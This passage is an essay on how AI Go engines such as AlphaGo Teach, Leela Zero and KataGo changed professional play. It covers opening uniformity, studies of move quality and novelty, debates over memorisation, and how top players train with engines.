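When the tool appeared, Uberdude worried in pookpooi's forum thread that it would make Go more like chess, where players memorise long opening lines. DeepMind hoped to encourage creativity, but Uberdude asked whether people would want to keep playing openings that AlphaGo had rated badly. Two weeks later he saw Ke Jie's interview as a sign that this was happening. Fadedsun, another member, replied that a difference of half a percentage point didn't make the other moves bad, and that Go was flexible enough for players to ignore AlphaGo's top-rated move.

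Fadedsun's reply is convincing for a single choice between good moves, especially among amateurs, who make much larger mistakes later, but it is weaker for a whole opening. Spight and Uberdude discussed the same argument with amateurs in mind in *Fun with sanrensei* in 2019. Spight warned against dismissing even a 2-point loss of territory. He wrote that such a loss would hardly matter if the rest of a player's opening were perfect, but that it never is.

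Margins are even smaller among top professionals. Three of the five games in the Xinao Cup final were won by 1.5 points or less, so a slight disadvantage from the opening might have decided one. Professionals therefore have good reason to copy a program's moves even when they would enjoy playing others more, and Choi and colleagues' figures suggest that many did.

Some professionals thought AI had made the game poorer. Lee Sedol complained that after AlphaGo, Go "became a game with a predetermined answer" and asked what role that left for a professional, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. Nie Weiping, one of China's most famous players, installed an AI training system in his Go school but warned his students that relying on it too much would make their openings alike, Xinmin Weekly (2026) reported. He wanted them to use AI to break habits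 of thought while keeping their own creativity. In the same article, the player Hu Yuqing said that memorising a program's moves without understanding them did little to make a player stronger.

AI was not the only cause of uniformity, however. The least varied year in Beheim's record for the first two moves was 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Beheim links the earlier decline in variety to a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones, in which a successful idea can quickly displace its rivals. He also found nothing after AlphaGo to match the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals such as Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru experimented with radical openings. When the tool was released, one sceptic in pookpooi's thread cited the same period to argue that old professional games already offered plenty of unfamiliar ideas.

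Choi and colleagues measured the convergence over only eight moves in a corner, and games often last more than 200 moves. They found that professionals now spend less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare their moves with a program.

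## Did players learn from this tool or from the programs that followed?

On 25 October 2017, less than seven weeks before AlphaGo Teach opened, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Professionals' openings improved measurably over the next two years. Most of that improvement probably came from engines that players could run on their own games, but the researchers who measured it didn't test the effect of AlphaGo Teach separately.

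### What changed after October 2017

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with the moves that Leela Zero would have played in the same positions. The games ran from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move they calculated

gap = W(program's move) − W(player's move)

where W is the win rate that Leela Zero gives the player after the move. If the program's choice would leave the player at 52% and the move played leaves 49%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.49 points, but half of the moves had gaps below 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes raised the average.

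The gap barely changed from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016 until Leela Zero's release. It then narrowed clearly, mostly in moves 1–50. In the middle of the game (moves 51–140), professionals did no better than before AlphaGo, even though they had the most room to improve there.

The lack of progress before October 2017 is surprising because professionals were already copying AlphaGo's moves by then. Shin, Kim and Kim attribute it to the fact that a game record contains only the moves. A player using Leela Zero through a graphical interface such as Lizzie could also see the win rates of the alternatives, the replies the program predicted, and how much worse a different move would be. They call this access to the program's "reasoning process".

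To test the explanation, Shin, Kim and Kim compared professionals who spent at least six months in South Korea's compulsory military service after the programs appeared with professionals who were not serving. Those in the army could enter at most about one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. After Leela Zero's release, the gap fell by 0.278 percentage points more among those not serving. Each player makes 25 of the first 50 moves, so if the gains add up, the difference comes to about 7 percentage points by the end of the opening. Between AlphaGo's match and the release, the difference was 0.076 points and not statistically significant. Players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no significant decline, which suggests that army life alone does not explain the result.

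The smaller figure is too imprecise to rule out that players learned from AlphaGo's games. Its standard error was 0.133, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of about 0.34 points to a loss of 0.18, and the earlier effect could have been as large as the later one. The trend across all the players is better evidence that most of the improvement came late. Conscripts also missed their colleagues' study groups, which would have hurt them more in 2018 than in 2015 because opening theory was changing faster.

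Shin, Kim and Kim treat AlphaGo as a program that the public knew only through its moves, and don't mention AlphaGo Teach. Yet the tool provided win rates for competing moves and showed what AlphaGo would play next, which is the kind of information they credit for the improvement. The tool also launched during the last period in their study. Their result therefore makes it more plausible that players could learn from the tool, but doesn't show that they did.

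### Was it only memorisation?

According to Ke Jie, Peng Liyao had memorised the tool's lines. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked whether professionals in general had done more than memorise. They used KataGo, a later open-source engine, to evaluate 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

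They also looked for the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the collection. This move tends to come later as the collection grows, but it came earlier after strong AI arrived. Before AI, new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which left new moves only 0.09 points worse on average.

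Shin and colleagues ran several tests to see whether memorisation could explain the improvement. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's first choice, and when they removed those, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. But a professional reciting a line from AlphaGo Teach would also sometimes play a move that wasn't KataGo's first choice, because Master and KataGo can prefer different moves of nearly equal value.

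Moves 21–50 also improved, although 99% of openings had become unique by move 21, so players could rarely have memorised the best move for the exact position. They could still have used memorised corner sequences on unfamiliar boards, and professionals' corner play was becoming more uniform in these years.

A third test examined the move played immediately after an opponent departed from the engine's choice. These replies had improved too, which suggests that players learned more than the program's main line. They may, however, have memorised refutations as well. For example, the tool showed the crawl that punishes a popular hane, and a player who had learned it would pass this test from memory.

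Finally, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the record, as if they had been played before the human games of the AI era, so that any novelty players had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But programs playing each other rarely enter the lines that begin with a typical human choice, which are the lines a professional would study to prepare for a human opponent.

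Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. This is convincing because there are far too many positions by move 40 to learn an answer for each. Memorised fragments may still account for more of the improvement than the tests suggest. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), a competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale argues that the same data show AI having a minimal effect on human performance. Shin, Kim and Kim's flat result from move 51 onwards supports this view for the middle game. The improvement in the opening is harder to dismiss, although a player gains little from it against an opponent who has improved just as much.

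### Three starting dates, none of them December 2017

Researchers disagree about when AI arrived in Go. Shin and colleagues date it to AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, but treat the developments of 2016 and 2017 as one series of events. Shin, Kim and Kim add October 2017 as a second date. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, use February 2017, when Pascutto updated his earlier program, Leela, with deep learning. They describe the updated version as the first public program at least as strong as the best human.

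Choi and colleagues studied the first 30 moves of professionals' games from 2015 to 2019. They found that the players' moves had averaged 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's, but that this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%, after February 2017. Much of the gain came from avoiding blunders. Moves that lost 10 points or more became rarer, and the worst mistake in a game became 4 to 7 points smaller.

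An improvement after each of these dates does little to show which event caused it. All three "after" periods include 2018 and 2019, so a change that began in early 2018 could produce a positive result for any of them. The weekly averages in the 2021 paper are more informative because they began to rise soon after the Leela update. The tool cannot have caused that part of the rise, though Master's online games might have.

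AlphaGo Zero's published games were another source of new openings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said that professionals now study the joseki Zero played and that these have become the norm in top competitions. A professional who played a new corner sequence in spring 2018 could have learned it from Zero's games, the tool, an engine, or a recent tournament.

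The best argument that players learned from AlphaGo Teach is that it was probably the strongest source of opening advice available to the public in its first few months, over the winter. Leela Zero learned from scratch, using games generated on volunteers' computers, and took months to overtake professionals. Ke Jie's complaint and the rapid change in first moves in 2018 fit this account, but timing alone does not show that players learned from the tool.

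The surviving file would allow a better test, which none of these studies attempted. Researchers could compare professionals' moves in positions that the tool contained with their moves in similar positions that it left out, before and after 11 December 2017. They could also look for moves that Master preferred and later engines did not. If professionals suddenly played those moves more often that winter and then less often afterward, the change would be hard to attribute to anything but the tool.

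### From a fixed book to an engine

AlphaGo Teach remained useful for a time after strong engines became available. It ran in a browser, while a strong engine needed a good graphics card, and each of the tool's win rates came from a much longer search than a home computer would normally run on one position. But an engine could analyze positions DeepMind had not anticipated.

| | AlphaGo's published games | AlphaGo Teach | Engine with an interface such as Lizzie |
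|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates for alternative moves | No | In the stored positions | In any position |
| Replies to a player's own idea | No | Only if the tree contains it | Yes |
| Review of a player's own game | No | Until the game leaves the tree | The whole game |
| Deeper search on request | No | No | Yes |

More than half of the games in Shin and colleagues' collection had departed from all earlier games before move 10. Such games soon leave a fixed opening book too, and a player's worst mistakes usually come after that. With an engine, players could find where they had been too optimistic, try the move they had wanted to play, and see how the program punished it.

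Facebook's ELF OpenGo gave professionals another strong engine in 2018. The following year David Wu, who had explained AlphaGo Teach's win rates on the Life in 19x19 forum as lightvector, published KataGo. KataGo estimates the final score and who will own each intersection, as well as the win rate. A player can see that a move loses 2 points of territory, which AlphaGo Teach could not show.

### How professionals train in 2026

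South Korean professionals now use KataGo more than any other program, according to *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Michelle Kim's 2026 feature for MIT Technology Review. The same text appears in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens KataGo every morning and rearranges the stones around its suggested move, trying to work out why it chose that move. A 2022 study by the Korean league found that 37.5% of his moves matched an AI's, compared with an average of 28.5%.

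Players still find the program's choices hard to understand. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, told Michelle Kim that learning from AI meant developing an intuition more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that top players can imitate the moves but have not worked out the general principles behind them.

The term "reasoning process" overstates what Shin, Kim and Kim found useful, because an engine displays evaluations and sequences, and the player has to supply the reasons, as with AlphaGo Teach. A reader commenting on Henrik Karlsson's website offers a sensible way to reconcile the two views. Seeing how a program refutes a tempting move can help a lot even if the player mostly gains better pattern recognition, because it provides many more examples to learn from.

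Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 shows how this preparation can fail. He received a two-stone handicap, which is roughly one extra move at the start (Lantz, *go lives*). He lost the first game and said afterwards that the third move had surprised him and that everything he had prepared was useless after two moves (the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). He won the next two games. According to a Korean report summarised by technews (*シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*, 2026), he blamed the loss on imitating AI's opening play, which had drawn him into heavy fighting, and said that it mattered more to build the game in his own style. That account is second-hand, and three handicap games are not much evidence, but Shin, the world's most accomplished student of AI, evidently did not find imitation sufficient.

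### Who gained most?

In Choi and colleagues' 2021 paper, the quality of opening moves rose by 0.21 to 0.27 percentage points more among professionals under 28 than among older ones. Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AI. Professionals everywhere could see the same tournament games, so both differences suggest that using the programs mattered.

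It is less clear whether AI helped weaker professionals catch up. Michelle Kim reports that it narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings, and that women benefited because they no longer needed access to the male circles where the best players trained. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Kim Chae-young said that checking men's games with AI had shown her that they made mistakes too, which "broke the psychological barrier". The careers of individual players don't measure AI's effect, but the explanation is plausible because a free program gives everyone the same advice.

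A stronger player can still learn more from the same program. Mok Jin-seok, the head coach of South Korea's national team, said that Shin Jin-seo absorbed AI's moves better than other professionals, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*. Top players also converged faster on a few corner patterns, which suggests the same thing. A popular claim that the weakest professionals soon surpassed the best players of the years before AI seems to be wrong. The reader on Karlsson's website objected that it came from misreading a graph.

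### More complicated games

Most of this research concerns openings, but in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied how much different parts of the board depend on each other during the first 200 moves. They treated groups of stones and contested empty areas as points in a network. To measure the links between them, they repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed. Two areas are strongly linked if they are close together and their forecasts tend to change together, after adjusting for their size and safety.

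Their measure of "strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. If every link has strength w, two linked areas have a tension of w, and so do four areas in two separate pairs. Three areas all linked to one another have a tension of 2w. The number is high when a player cannot settle one part of the board without affecting several others.

Professional games from 2016 onwards had consistently higher tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and came close to the level of Leela Zero's games. In balanced positions, professionals' error rate rose steadily into the late middle game, while the engines' seemed to stay low, so professionals had not simply become better at handling tension. High tension is also not a sign of skill in itself, since beginners' games have the most because of their crowded local fights.

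The timing doesn't fit the paper's title well. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising after 2008, and peaked in 2016–19. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had little reason to copy programs much weaker than themselves. Something else probably started the trend, and AI may then have accelerated it. Cerioli and colleagues grouped the games into four-year periods, and 2016–19 includes AlphaGo's matches, AlphaGo Teach and all three of the open-source engines discussed here.

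### Teaching the idea instead of the move

Researchers have tried a more direct method in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that succeeded AlphaGo Zero and learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts that human players did not already know, then chose positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them.

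AlphaGo Teach organised its material by opening sequence, so a student might meet the same idea in dozens of branches without noticing the connection, whereas the chess experiment grouped positions by idea. Four players are too few to show how well this works in general, and improvement on selected positions may not carry over to tournament games. Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has studied the Go concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, told Michelle Kim that Go players have probably learned only a small part of what they could from AI.
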